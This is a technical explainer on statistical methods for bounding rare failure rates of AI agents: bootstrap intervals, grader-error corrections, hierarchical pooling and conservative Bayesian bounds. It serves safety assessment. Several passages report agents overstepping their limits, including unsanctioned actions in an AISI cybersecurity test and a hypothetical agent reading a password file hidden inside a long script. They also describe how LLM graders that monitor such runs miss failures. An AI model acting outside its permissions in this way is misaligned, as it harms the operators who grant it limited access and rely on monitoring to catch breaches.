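If no run fails, every redraw has a failure rate of zero and the interval has no width. A parametric bootstrap has the same problem if the fitted rate is zero, and the BCa correction becomes zero divided by zero. The assessor can instead use the exact upper bound for a test with no failures, but has to assume a correlation between runs, because it can't be estimated when every run passes. For 200 runs with no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.5% only if the runs are independent. With a correlation of 0.37, taken from tests of a similar agent, the 200 runs would be equivalent to about 80 independent runs and the bound would be 3.7%. If each scenario either always passed or always failed, they would be equivalent to 40 and the bound would be 7.2%.

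The problem remains when the test has a single failure. With 1 failure in 40 independent trials, the percentile interval ends at 7.5%, while the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval extends to 13.2%. If the true rate were 10%, a test of 40 trials would have at most one failure about 8% of the time, so the bootstrap excludes a rate that the data do not rule out. Like the normal approximation, the redraws centre on the observed 2.5% and take their spread from it. BCa gives an upper end of about 12.5% if redraws equal to the original estimate count half towards its correction, but 7.5% if they do not count.

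Few clusters also make the interval too narrow. With G clusters, the bootstrap variance of an average is only (G−1)/G of what it should be, or 7/8 for the company's eight families. Eight families give only a rough estimate of how much families differ. One remedy is to use the corrected standard error of 1.51 points and replace the bell-curve multiplier of 1.96 with 2.36, the value from a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom. This raises the upper end from 5.0% to 5.6%, but the lower end becomes negative because the interval is still symmetrical.

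For the company's decision, a better approximation is to put the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula and keep the observed failure rate, as survey statisticians do. An effective sample size of 80 and a failure rate of 2% give 1.6 failures, and the beta-distribution form of the formula accepts fractions. The one-sided upper bound is then about 7%, compared with 4.5% for 200 independent runs. This bound is still approximate, because the effective sample size comes from two failing scenarios.

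No adjustment of this kind can reveal a failure that is absent from the data. Six of the company's families have no failures in any redraw because they had none in the test. If the agent often oversteps its permissions when it moves a database, and no scenario involves moving a database, the interval does not reflect that risk. The testers need new kinds of scenario to find it.

### A simulation with clustered questions

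Bowyer and colleagues tested several intervals on simulated data in which questions came in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. For each simulated test, they drew an overall success rate evenly between 0 and 1 and a number, d, that controlled how similar the clusters' success rates were. They then drew a success rate for each cluster around the overall rate, and a right or wrong answer for each question. The correlation between answers in the same cluster is 1/(1+d), which averages about 0.6 in their setup, so these answers were typically more strongly correlated than the company's repeated runs.

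In small tests, normal-approximation intervals had too little coverage, with or without the clustered standard error. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian interval from a model with clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Calculating it involves drawing many pairs of overall rate and d from the prior, weighting each pair by how well it predicts the results, and taking percentiles of the weighted rates. This resembles a bootstrap, but it samples parameter values instead of resampling the data, so the interval keeps some width even when there are no failures.

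The comparison favours the Bayesian interval because the data came from the model and priors that the interval used, as in their simulation with independent questions. With mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation, and often did better in small tests. Their results are good evidence that a clustered standard error is not enough to make an interval reliable in a small test, but not that this model suits a system that fails once in a hundred runs.

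### Counting actions or runs

In AISI's cybersecurity test, the 19 unsanctioned actions cannot be used as the number of failures because one run can contain several. For example, both actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run. Of the 122 runs, 10 failed, which gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 4% to 15% for the failure rate per run.

That interval is probably too narrow, because later agents reused what an earlier one had left online. Some runs also shared a misconfigured prompt that led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope.

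Redrawing the 122 runs individually would not correct for this, because the runs depend on one another. The assessor would have to redraw groups of runs, where no group could affect another, such as batches that each started after someone had removed every trace of the last one. If all the runs could reach the same public website, there may be only one such group, and no bootstrap can estimate variation from a single unit. It would be better to isolate the runs from each other before the test.

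### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies the bootstrap on a large scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) explains the calculation in a March note on its modelling assumptions. If t is the length of the task, h the time horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

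1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR fits h and β separately for each model, using about 230 tasks in about 80 families. Each family contains 1 to 20 tasks, and METR gives less weight to each task in a large family. It then repeatedly resamples families, then tasks, then attempts, and refits the curve to each complete resample.

METR typically runs each task six to eight times, but the repeats add little information. Among tasks that take a human 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third. These figures imply a correlation of at least about two thirds between attempts at the same task, so six attempts give no more information than about 1.4 independent ones.

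The number of relevant tasks matters far more, and it has been small. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about the older suite, only 14 tasks took one to four hours, the range that determined the estimates for 2025's leading models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

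Newer models soon became too capable for the larger suite to measure reliably. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the upper ends of both intervals come from extending the fitted curve beyond the data. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

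A bootstrap interval can be very wide when a model passes nearly every question. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra can do a 7.2-hour task without writing out its reasoning, with an interval from 13 minutes to no upper limit. Even this interval excludes redraws in which success rates vary too little between questions.

METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The update adds tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

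In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake in its fitting program. The program penalized steep curves, which made every curve too shallow and raised the 50% time horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. More tasks would not have exposed the mistake. The bootstrap could not reveal it either, because METR fitted every redraw with the same penalty, which shifted all the results together and left the error out of the spread between them.

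To find errors of this kind, an assessor has to change the statistical model and compare the results. METR fitted several other curves to the results for Opus 4.6, and the reasonable ones gave 50% time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. In the original data, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve and pushed its 50% point towards longer tasks.

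When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the same model's estimate fell by 40%, to about 7 hours, mostly because this removed a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. The bootstrap allows for this sensitivity to the choice of tasks, which METR considers the main source of uncertainty. Most of the alternative estimates stayed within the published intervals.

Those intervals leave out errors in the task lengths, because a redrawn task keeps its recorded length. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In its analysis, about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. METR's rough correction for this noise reduces the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. METR is very unsure how large the correction should be, because adding a similar amount of noise to the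 data sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the estimated time horizon.

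## Correcting the estimate for mistakes by the grader

The intervals so far treat every recorded pass and failure as correct. But when failures are rare, even an accurate grader can report more false failures than real ones.

Suppose the invented company's developers repair the agent and its true failure rate falls to 0.2%, though nobody knows this yet. The testers draw 10,000 new runs at random from the company's real work. Experts cannot read that many logs, so a language model grades them, flagging each run in which the agent seems to have acted outside its permissions. This grader has a 90% chance of flagging a run that really failed (its sensitivity, s) and a 1% chance of flagging a run that really passed (its false-alarm rate, f).

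On average, 20 of the 10,000 runs are failures, and the grader flags 18 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,980 passes. The grader therefore flags about 1.2% of the runs, which is six times the true failure rate and above the company's limit of 1%. Only about 15% of the runs it flags are failures.

High agreement with experts does not rule this out. The grader agrees with them on 99% of runs, but a grader that never flagged anything would agree on 99.8%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against using agreement to justify tests on uncorrected grades. In his simulations with pass-or-fail data, higher agreement reduced false findings but did not eliminate them.

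### The misclassification correction

If p is the true failure rate, the flagged rate r is made up of detected failures and false alarms:

r = p·s + (1−p)·f

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

For the company, this is (1.178% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.2%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They also show that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true failure rate is below a certain threshold and too low when it is above. For the company's grader, that threshold is about 9%.

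The correction works well only if the testers know f accurately, because it subtracts f from a flagged rate that is nearly equal to it. Suppose experts check 300 passes and find that the grader flagged 3 of them. The estimate of f is then 1%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The corrected failure rate is 1.1% if f is 0.2%, and −2% if f is 2.9%. Negative values are impossible, since a useful grader's flagged rate can't be lower than its false-alarm rate. But 1.1% is possible, so the company still can't say that the agent meets its limit.

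Lee and colleagues derive an approximate variance that includes both grader rates. With n graded runs, m₀ checked passes and m₁ checked failures, it is

[ r(1−r)/n + (1−p)² f(1−f)/m₀ + p² s(1−s)/m₁ ] / (s−f)²

If the experts also check 20 known failures, the company's standard error is 0.66 percentage points, more than three times the failure rate. About 97% of the variance comes from uncertainty about f, so grading another million runs with the model would barely reduce it. If the experts had graded 300 randomly chosen runs and ignored the model, the standard error would have been 0.26 points.

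With many labels, the correction is more precise than the same number of expert grades only if

[ (1−p) f(1−f) + p s(1−s) ] / (s−f)² < p(1−p)

For a true failure rate of 0.2% and a sensitivity of 90%, this requires a false-alarm rate below about 0.14%. In general, when failures are rare, the grader's false-alarm rate has to be lower than the true failure rate. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven model graders met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

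Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. They convert the tolerated failure rate into a tolerated flagged rate, which is f + (s−f)·1% for the company, and subtract a margin for uncertainty in the flags and in both grader rates. With the company's figures and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a bad agent, an agent would pass only if its flagged rate were below about 0.9%. Even an agent that never failed would usually be rejected, because the grader would flag 1% of its runs. They present the 5% risk as guaranteed, but their theorem adds an error term that grows when experts have labelled few failures or few passes. They acknowledge that the method may be imprecise when failures are rare and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds to address this.

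The correction can also fail completely when labels are scarce. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. One of the grader's rates for a film dataset was estimated from three labels. Three of the four corrected results were below zero.

### Reusing the grader's error rates

The checked runs need not have the same failure rate as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the failure rate changes, as long as s and f stay the same. A team could therefore measure s and f once, on a collection with many known failures, and reuse them.

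But s and f may differ from one system to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured s − f for a grader that marked two models' answers to biology questions, and found 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Any mismatch between the rates used in the correction and the grader's actual rates for a system biases the corrected result, and dividing by s − f makes the bias larger for weak graders. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

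A small change in the grader's false-alarm rate is enough to mislead the company. If the rate rose from 1% to 1.5% on a new version of the agent, perhaps because its logs were longer, and the testers kept using 1%, they would estimate a failure rate of 0.76% instead of 0.2%. They should therefore check a fresh sample of passes for each version before relying on the grader's old rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

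Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the estimate without calculating s or f. The model grades everything, experts regrade a random sample, and the assessor adds the average difference between the expert's grade and the model's. Write g = 1 for a flag and y = 1 for a failure according to the expert. With N runs that only the model grades and n that both grade, the estimate is

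p̂ = (1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − gⱼ)

The first sum covers the N runs and the second covers the n regraded ones. The variance is

σ²(y−g)/n + σ²(g)/N

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this. Expert labels alone have a variance of σ²(y)/n, so the method helps when the differences between the two graders vary less than the experts' grades do. For rare failures and a large N, this means that the model must disagree with the experts less often than the agent fails.

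The company's grader doesn't meet this condition. It disagrees with the experts on about 1% of runs, five times the failure rate. With 300 regraded runs, the standard error is 0.59 points, compared with 0.26 for the expert labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the misclassification correction in large samples, but here both are worse than using the expert labels alone.

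A later version, *PPI++* (2023), reduces the weight on a poor grader:

p̂ = ȳ + λ (ḡ_all − ḡ_sample)

Here ȳ is the failure rate in the experts' sample, ḡ_all is the flagged rate in the N runs, and ḡ_sample is the flagged rate in the regraded sample. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the expert labels, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The best λ for the company is about 0.15, close to the share of its flags that are real failures.

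With the best λ, the n expert labels are worth about n / (1 − ρ²·N/(N+n)) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the two graders' verdicts. The same grader, with 90% sensitivity and 1% false alarms, is much more useful when failures are common:

| True failure rate | Share of flags that are real | ρ² | Value of 300 expert labels with 10,000 model grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 15% | 0.14 | 350 labels |
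| 2% | 65% | 0.57 | 680 labels |
| 20% | 96% | 0.83 | 1,550 labels |

Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a model grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. By this rule, the company's grader would have been useful before the repair, when the failure rate was near 2%, but is too poor now.

These gains assume that the assessor knows the best λ, but it has to be estimated from the same few labels. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, tested the method on more than 50,000 answers from language models, estimating how often each model refused a request. For some models, the *PPI++* estimate had about 30% less error than an estimate from the labels alone, but for others it had up to 20% more. They suspect that *PPI++* does worse when the grader's verdicts vary little, as they do when flags are rare, because the formula for λ divides by the variance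 of the verdicts. Adding a constant to the denominator made the estimates about 10% better than labels alone in the cases where *PPI++* had done worse.

A more basic problem is that when failures are rare, the sample may contain none. For a random sample of 300 of the company's runs, the chance of this is 55%. The estimated λ is then zero, so the estimate is zero and the interval has no width. Arawjo's software does not report results from fewer than 15 human labels, but even 300 are too few here. The assessor should instead use the exact bound for a sample with no failures, which is about 1%.

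### Regrading every flag and a sample of the passes

The company can use its experts' time better by concentrating on the flagged runs, where most of the failures are:

1. The model grades all 10,000 runs and flags 118.
2. Experts regrade every flagged run and confirm 18 failures.
3. Experts regrade a random sample of the 9,882 unflagged runs, say 300.
4. The assessor weights each failure by one over the probability that its run would be regraded.

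If πᵢ is that probability and N is now the total number of runs, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum covers all regraded runs. A flagged run has π = 1, so a failure there counts once. An unflagged run has a 3% chance of being in the sample, so a failure there counts about 33 times. If the experts found one failure among the 300, the estimate would rise from 0.18% to 0.51%.

Over many repetitions of the test, this estimate would have a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points, compared with 0.22 if the experts graded the same number of runs (418) chosen at random. The estimate does not require the grader's error rates to be known or stable. But there are only about two missed failures among the 9,882 unflagged runs, so 94% of samples would contain none. In those cases the estimate would be 0.18%, and the usual formula for its standard error would not account for missed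 failures.

An exact bound allows for failures the grader missed. If 300 randomly chosen unflagged runs all pass, up to 1.0% of the unflagged runs could be failures at 95% confidence. Adding the 18 confirmed failures gives an upper bound of about 1.2% for these 10,000 runs. If the sample were about 360 runs and all of them passed, the bound would fall to 1%. A claim about future runs needs a somewhat larger sample, because the number of detected failures also varies by chance.

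Checking only the flags would save most of this work, but it can't show how many failures the grader missed. Eighteen confirmed failures could mean 20 failures and a sensitivity of 90%, or 200 failures and a sensitivity of 9%. In the second case, the agent's failure rate would be 2%, twice the limit.

The testers could measure sensitivity separately by planting known failures among the logs. If the grader flags 18 of 20, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 68% to 99%. Dividing the confirmed rate of 0.18% by these values gives a failure rate between 0.18% and 0.26%, before allowing for chance in the confirmed rate. This range is far narrower than the sample of passes can provide, but it relies on the planted failures being as hard to spot as real ones, so the sample of passes is the safer basis for a decision. For example, an agent that reads a password file in plain view is easier to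 catch than one that does so inside a long script.

Experts should also regrade without seeing the grader's verdict, with flagged and unflagged runs mixed together. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the verdict, which biased the human labels towards it. This bias makes a grader look more accurate than it is. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) provides a framework for calculating how many human labels are needed for a given precision. It recommends keeping expert judgement as the standard in safety assessment.

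### Wrong reference answers

In many benchmarks, a program rather than a human or a model grades each response by comparing it with a stored reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, the program marks a correct response as a failure. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect system has a measured failure rate of about 5%.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for such errors in fifteen benchmarks on which models already scored highly. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 300 school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K, they removed 26 badly written questions and corrected one wrong answer. These made up 9% of the sample, although their introduction gives 5%. Leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K at the time,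 so faulty questions could account for most or all of their measured failures.

But the errors in the benchmarks also hid real failures. After the corrections, none of the models tested, which were current in January 2025, answered every question correctly on most of the benchmarks. A developer who assumed the remaining 5% was all noise would have missed these failures.

Vendrow and colleagues note that their counts of faulty questions are lower bounds, because they did not inspect questions on which every model matched the reference answer. The models may all read an ambiguous question the same way or give the same wrong answer as the reference. Finding these cases requires checking a random sample of the questions that every model passed, just as the company has to sample its unflagged runs.

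Expert labels can be wrong too. For example, the maintainers in METR's code review often disagreed with their projects' earlier decisions. If the company's experts wrongly called one pass in 200 a failure, a perfect agent would appear to fail 0.5% of the time, however many runs they graded. A second expert should therefore review each confirmed failure, which costs little for 18 runs. Reviewing a few of the confirmed passes would show whether the experts also miss failures.

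## Combining sparse results with related tests and prior evidence

Six of the invented company's eight families of scenarios had no failures, but each family had only 25 runs. Zero failures in 25 runs is compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%. For each family, the testers also have results from the other seven and may know something about the agent from before the test. A statistical model can combine this evidence to give narrower intervals, but the assessor then has to defend the model's assumptions.

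### Partial pooling across families

An assessor can estimate a failure rate for each family by partial pooling, which assumes that each family has its own rate and that these rates come from a shared distribution. The assessor estimates that distribution from all the families together. This is a compromise between using only a family's own runs, which ignores the other 175, and giving every family the overall rate of 2%, which hides any family with a higher rate.

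In the Beta–binomial model, the shared distribution is a beta distribution. If family j has a failure rate of qⱼ and yⱼ failures in nⱼ runs, then

qⱼ ~ Beta(a, b)

yⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, qⱼ)

where "~" means "follows the distribution". Given a and b, the estimate for the family is

(a + yⱼ) / (a + b + nⱼ)

The shared distribution therefore acts like *a* + *b* extra runs, *a* of them failures, added to each family's results. It pulls the estimated failure rate strongly towards the mean for a family with few runs and barely changes it for a family with thousands.

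The company can estimate a and b from how much the families differ. The variance of the eight observed rates is 0.0018, while chance alone would produce about 0.0008 if every family had a true rate of 2%. The excess implies that a+b is about 17, and a mean of 2% then makes a about 0.34. The results are as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Failures in the family | Family's runs only | Full pooling | Partial pooling |
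|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 25 | 12% (3% to 31%) | 2% (0.5% to 5.0%) | 8.0% (1.9% to 17.7%) |
| 1 in 25 | 4% (0.1% to 20%) | 2% (0.5% to 5.0%) | 3.2% (0.2% to 10.2%) |
| 0 in 25 (six families) | 0% (0% to 14%) | 2% (0.5% to 5.0%) | 0.8% (0% to 4.8%) |

The first two columns use Clopper–Pearson intervals and the last uses credible intervals. Partial pooling helps the clean families most, cutting the upper end of their interval from 14% to 4.8%. The fitted distribution also covers kinds of job that the testers never tried, if those jobs resemble the eight families. It gives a new family an expected failure rate of 2% and a 5% chance of a rate above 8.7%.

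The intervals in the last column are too narrow because they treat a and b as known, and eight families are too few to estimate either precisely. With the mean held at 2%, the company's results are at least half as probable under any value of a+b from 5 to 100 as under the best-fitting value. As a+b rises across that range, the estimate for the worst family falls from 10.3% to 4.0%. A fully Bayesian analysis accounts for this uncertainty by giving a and b their own prior, called a hyperprior, and averaging over their plausible values.

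The model also treats the 25 runs in a family as independent given the family's failure rate, but runs of the same scenario tend to fail together. With the correlation of 0.37 estimated earlier, 25 runs in five scenarios give only about as much information as 10 independent runs. Chance differences between scenarios could then explain all the variation between families, and the estimated failure rate for a new scenario would be 2% in every family. The estimate for the scenario that failed in three of its five runs would be about 45%. The 8.0% in the table therefore depends on a choice of model that the company's data can't settle.

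Partial pooling also assumes that the families are exchangeable. *Hierarchical Models*, a set of online notes on Bayesian statistics, defines this as the joint distribution of the rates not depending on how they are labelled. In practice, the assessor must have no reason before the test to expect a particular family to be worse. If one family involves handling passwords and the others involve fixing spelling mistakes in documentation, this assumption is wrong, and pooling would make the dangerous family look safer than it is. The assessor should then give the password family a separate mean or analyse it alone.

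### Logistic mixed models and HiBayES

A logistic mixed model pools the rates on a different scale. It uses the log odds, ln(q/(1−q)), which can take any value, and gives the families a bell-curve distribution:

ln(qⱼ/(1−qⱼ)) = β + uⱼ, with uⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here β sets the typical rate and σ sets the spread between families. A tutorial for the statistical program Stan fits both this logistic version and the beta version. The logistic version is more convenient for adding terms, such as task difficulty or the tools available to the agent.

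Staff at AISI built a framework of this kind for AI testing. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents it as suitable for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The framework can represent several levels at once, such as models, subject areas and tasks. Software estimates the parameters by drawing thousands of values from their posterior distribution in four separate random sequences.

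Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated it with three worked examples. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their statistical model gave 95% credible intervals for accuracy of 44% to 49% on coding and 83% to 85% on reasoning. The conventional 95% intervals would be about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, so the two methods agree almost exactly here. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that conventional methods are overconfident, but they compare their 95% intervals with the narrower conventional standard errors, which correspond to intervals of only about 68%.

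The overall accuracy differs more. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning, while HiBayES gives about 66%, midway between the accuracies for the two subject areas. Luettgau and colleagues prefer the midpoint. The correct weights depend on how often each kind of question comes up in use, so neither method is right in general.

The third example is closer to the company's problem. Several AI models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, about ten times each. On most tasks, an AI model either always passed or always failed. A binomial model fitted these results poorly. A Beta–binomial model, which lets each task have its own success probability, scored better on a standard measure of expected accuracy on new data, which supports using it for repeated runs of an agent.

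There is less evidence for very small tests. The GAIA example had few runs per task but 11,650 in total, and the other two examples had hundreds or thousands of questions in each category. Luettgau and colleagues did not check the coverage of their intervals by simulating tests with known success rates. Bowyer and colleagues did this for a related model with clusters, and their simulation better supports using Bayesian intervals in small tests.

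HiBayES's recommended checks are still useful. The random sequences should agree with one another, and the software should report few or no divergences (numerical failures). Before fitting, the assessor should simulate data from the prior and check that the results look plausible. This last check would show the company why it should not copy the priors from the first example. Those priors put less than a one-in-a-thousand chance on a typical failure rate below 1%, and a 95% chance on a spread σ below 0.2 between subject areas. With a typical failure rate of 2%, a spread of 0.2 means that nearly all families lie between 1.4% and 2.9%. Thousands of answers outweighed these assumptions in the coding and reasoning data, but 25 runs per family would not.

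Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent when one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe with sparse data. An untested model's interval covers nearly every possible rate, so the model would count as equivalent to almost any other.

### Precision gained from other tasks and models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI assistance helps beginners with laboratory work. The researchers analysed five tasks both separately and with partial pooling. They chose the pooled version, with a term added for each participant's skill, because it predicted held-out results better. An assessor with enough data can make the same comparison instead of assuming that pooling helps.

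Pooling can also predict results over more attempts than were run. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimates the chance that a model passes a task on all k attempts, using far fewer than k attempts. The simple estimate raises each task's observed pass rate to the power of k, so a task that passed ten out of ten attempts gets a 100% chance of passing every time, however large k is. The paper instead fits one or more beta distributions to the tasks' success rates. Across 104 combinations of models and benchmarks, with 10 attempts per task and k = 60, this reduced the average error from 12.0 percentage points to 4.9, measured against results from 80 attempts per task.

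The same mistake is easy to make with the company's data. Two of the 40 scenarios, or 5%, failed at least once in five runs. A beta distribution with a mean of 2% and a correlation of 0.37 implies that about 12% of scenarios would fail at least once in 50 runs. Five runs were probably too few to reveal failures in some of the 38 scenarios that passed every time.

The benefit disappears once the assessor has run each task at least k times, the number of attempts the question requires. Tironi and colleagues recommend counting directly in that case. Their 95% intervals contained the 80-attempt result for all 20 models on AIME 2025, a set of 30 mathematics problems, but the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. The test was also easy to pass, because the intervals allowed for a different choice of problems while the comparison used the same 30.

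NIST's AI 800-3 report combined results across models as well as questions. It fitted generalized linear mixed models, a class that includes the logistic model above, to results from 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar estimates, but simple averages had the widest intervals, averages over repeated runs had narrower ones and the mixed model had the narrowest. Because all 22 models answered the same questions, the analysis can estimate how hard each question is and use that when judging any one model.

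NIST says this gain depends on the model being well specified. For example, a mixed model usually assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale. NIST notes that analysts can partly check such assumptions against the data, but the company can't check them well with two failing scenarios and a single agent. It would gain more from running the same scenarios on several earlier agents to see which scenarios tend to cause failures.

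The same statistical models can show why a score is imperfect. The AI models tested averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about tables and one with logical arguments. NIST found that, compared with results on the logical arguments, results on the table problems varied less between repeated runs of the same question but more between questions. For the table problems, adding questions would therefore improve precision more than adding repeats.

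All these methods depend on the assessor's choice of groups. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) forms the groups automatically by clustering prompts with similar meanings, and gives each cluster one success rate.

### How the prior decides when no run has failed

After a test with no failures, the data limit how high the failure rate could be but say nothing about where it lies below that limit. The prior fills the gap. Suppose an agent passes 100 independent runs. Three beta priors give these results:

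| Prior | Probability that the rate is below 1%, before the test | After 100 clean runs | 95% upper bound after 100 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1% | 64% | 2.9% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6% | 84% | 1.9% |
| Informative, Beta(1, 299) | 95% | 98% | 0.75% |

Statisticians often use the uniform and Jeffreys priors as neutral priors, yet the uniform prior gives an upper bound 50% higher. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, so its upper bound is smaller after a clean test. The informative prior is equivalent to starting from a uniform prior and adding 298 earlier clean runs. With that prior, the company would accept the agent, but it would also have accepted it before the 100 test runs, because the upper bound was already just under 1%.

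Partial pooling has the same problem. If tests find no failures in any of the eight families, the data can't show how much the families differ, so the hyperprior determines how far a result in one family applies to the others. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of systems built from several language-model agents, addresses this by running a hierarchical model under 32 settings of the hyperprior and reporting the range of the resulting average failure probabilities. A wide range means that the choice of prior matters. Each average leaves out the uncertainty around it, so the range is not a credible interval, and an assessor still needs an upper bound under each setting.

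### Conservative Bayesian inference

Instead of choosing one prior, an assessor can state only the beliefs that the evidence supports and use the least favourable prior that agrees with them. Researchers in software reliability call this conservative Bayesian inference. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a theorem for a common case. The assessor wants to show that the failure rate is at most L. Before the test, the assessor has confidence θ that the rate is at most a stricter target, t. After n independent runs without a failure, the probability that the rate is at most L cannot be lower than

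θ(1−t)ⁿ / [ θ(1−t)ⁿ + (1−θ)(1−L)ⁿ ]

The worst prior puts all its probability on two failure rates. It puts the favourable probability, θ, exactly at t, because a good system with that rate is the least likely to produce a clean test. It puts the rest just above L, where a bad system is most likely to pass. It puts none between t and L, because any probability there would support the claim.

Setting the expression equal to the required confidence c gives the number of clean runs:

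n ≥ ln[ c(1−θ) / ((1−c)θ) ] / ln[ (1−t)/(1−L) ]

For the company's limit of 1% and a required confidence of 95%, the results are:

| Belief before testing | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.1% | 83 |
| 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.5% | 149 |
| 50% confident that the rate is at most 0.1% | 326 |
| 10% confident that the rate is at most 0.1% | 569 |

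Without a prior, the exact bound requires 299 trials for a test with no failures. A strong, well-supported prior removes the need for most of those trials, but a weak prior requires more trials than using none.

Zhao and colleagues applied the theorem to the self-driving cars in Kalra and Paddock's study, which had found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

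A single failure can reverse the advantage of prior confidence. After one death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. This happens because the worst prior changes after a failure. It now gives a good system the lowest possible failure rate, which makes the failure look like strong evidence of a bad system. Zhao and colleagues set this rate at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile to represent unavoidable hardware faults.

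The company's result would be just as sensitive. If its assessor is 90% confident in a 0.1% failure rate and takes one in a million as the lowest possible rate, one failure raises the required test from 83 runs to 992, compared with 473 for the direct method. If the assessor sets no lowest rate, a good agent never fails under the worst prior, so one failure makes the claim impossible to support however many clean runs follow.

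### Claims that testing cannot improve

Sometimes an assessor needs a single failure probability for a calculation about a larger system. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, calculate the worst-case value of this figure. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a program's failure probability is below 0.0005. Before any test, the remaining 1% of doubt could mean the program is certain to fail, so the worst-case figure is 0.0105, about 21 times the expert's claim. After 50 runs without a failure, it falls to 0.000573, because a program that nearly always failed would not have passed them.

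More clean runs bring the figure closer to 0.0005 but never below it. Under Zhao and colleagues' theorem, likewise, no amount of testing supports a rate below the target t, because the expert has not said how the rate might be distributed below t. The worst-case prior therefore puts all the favourable probability at t.

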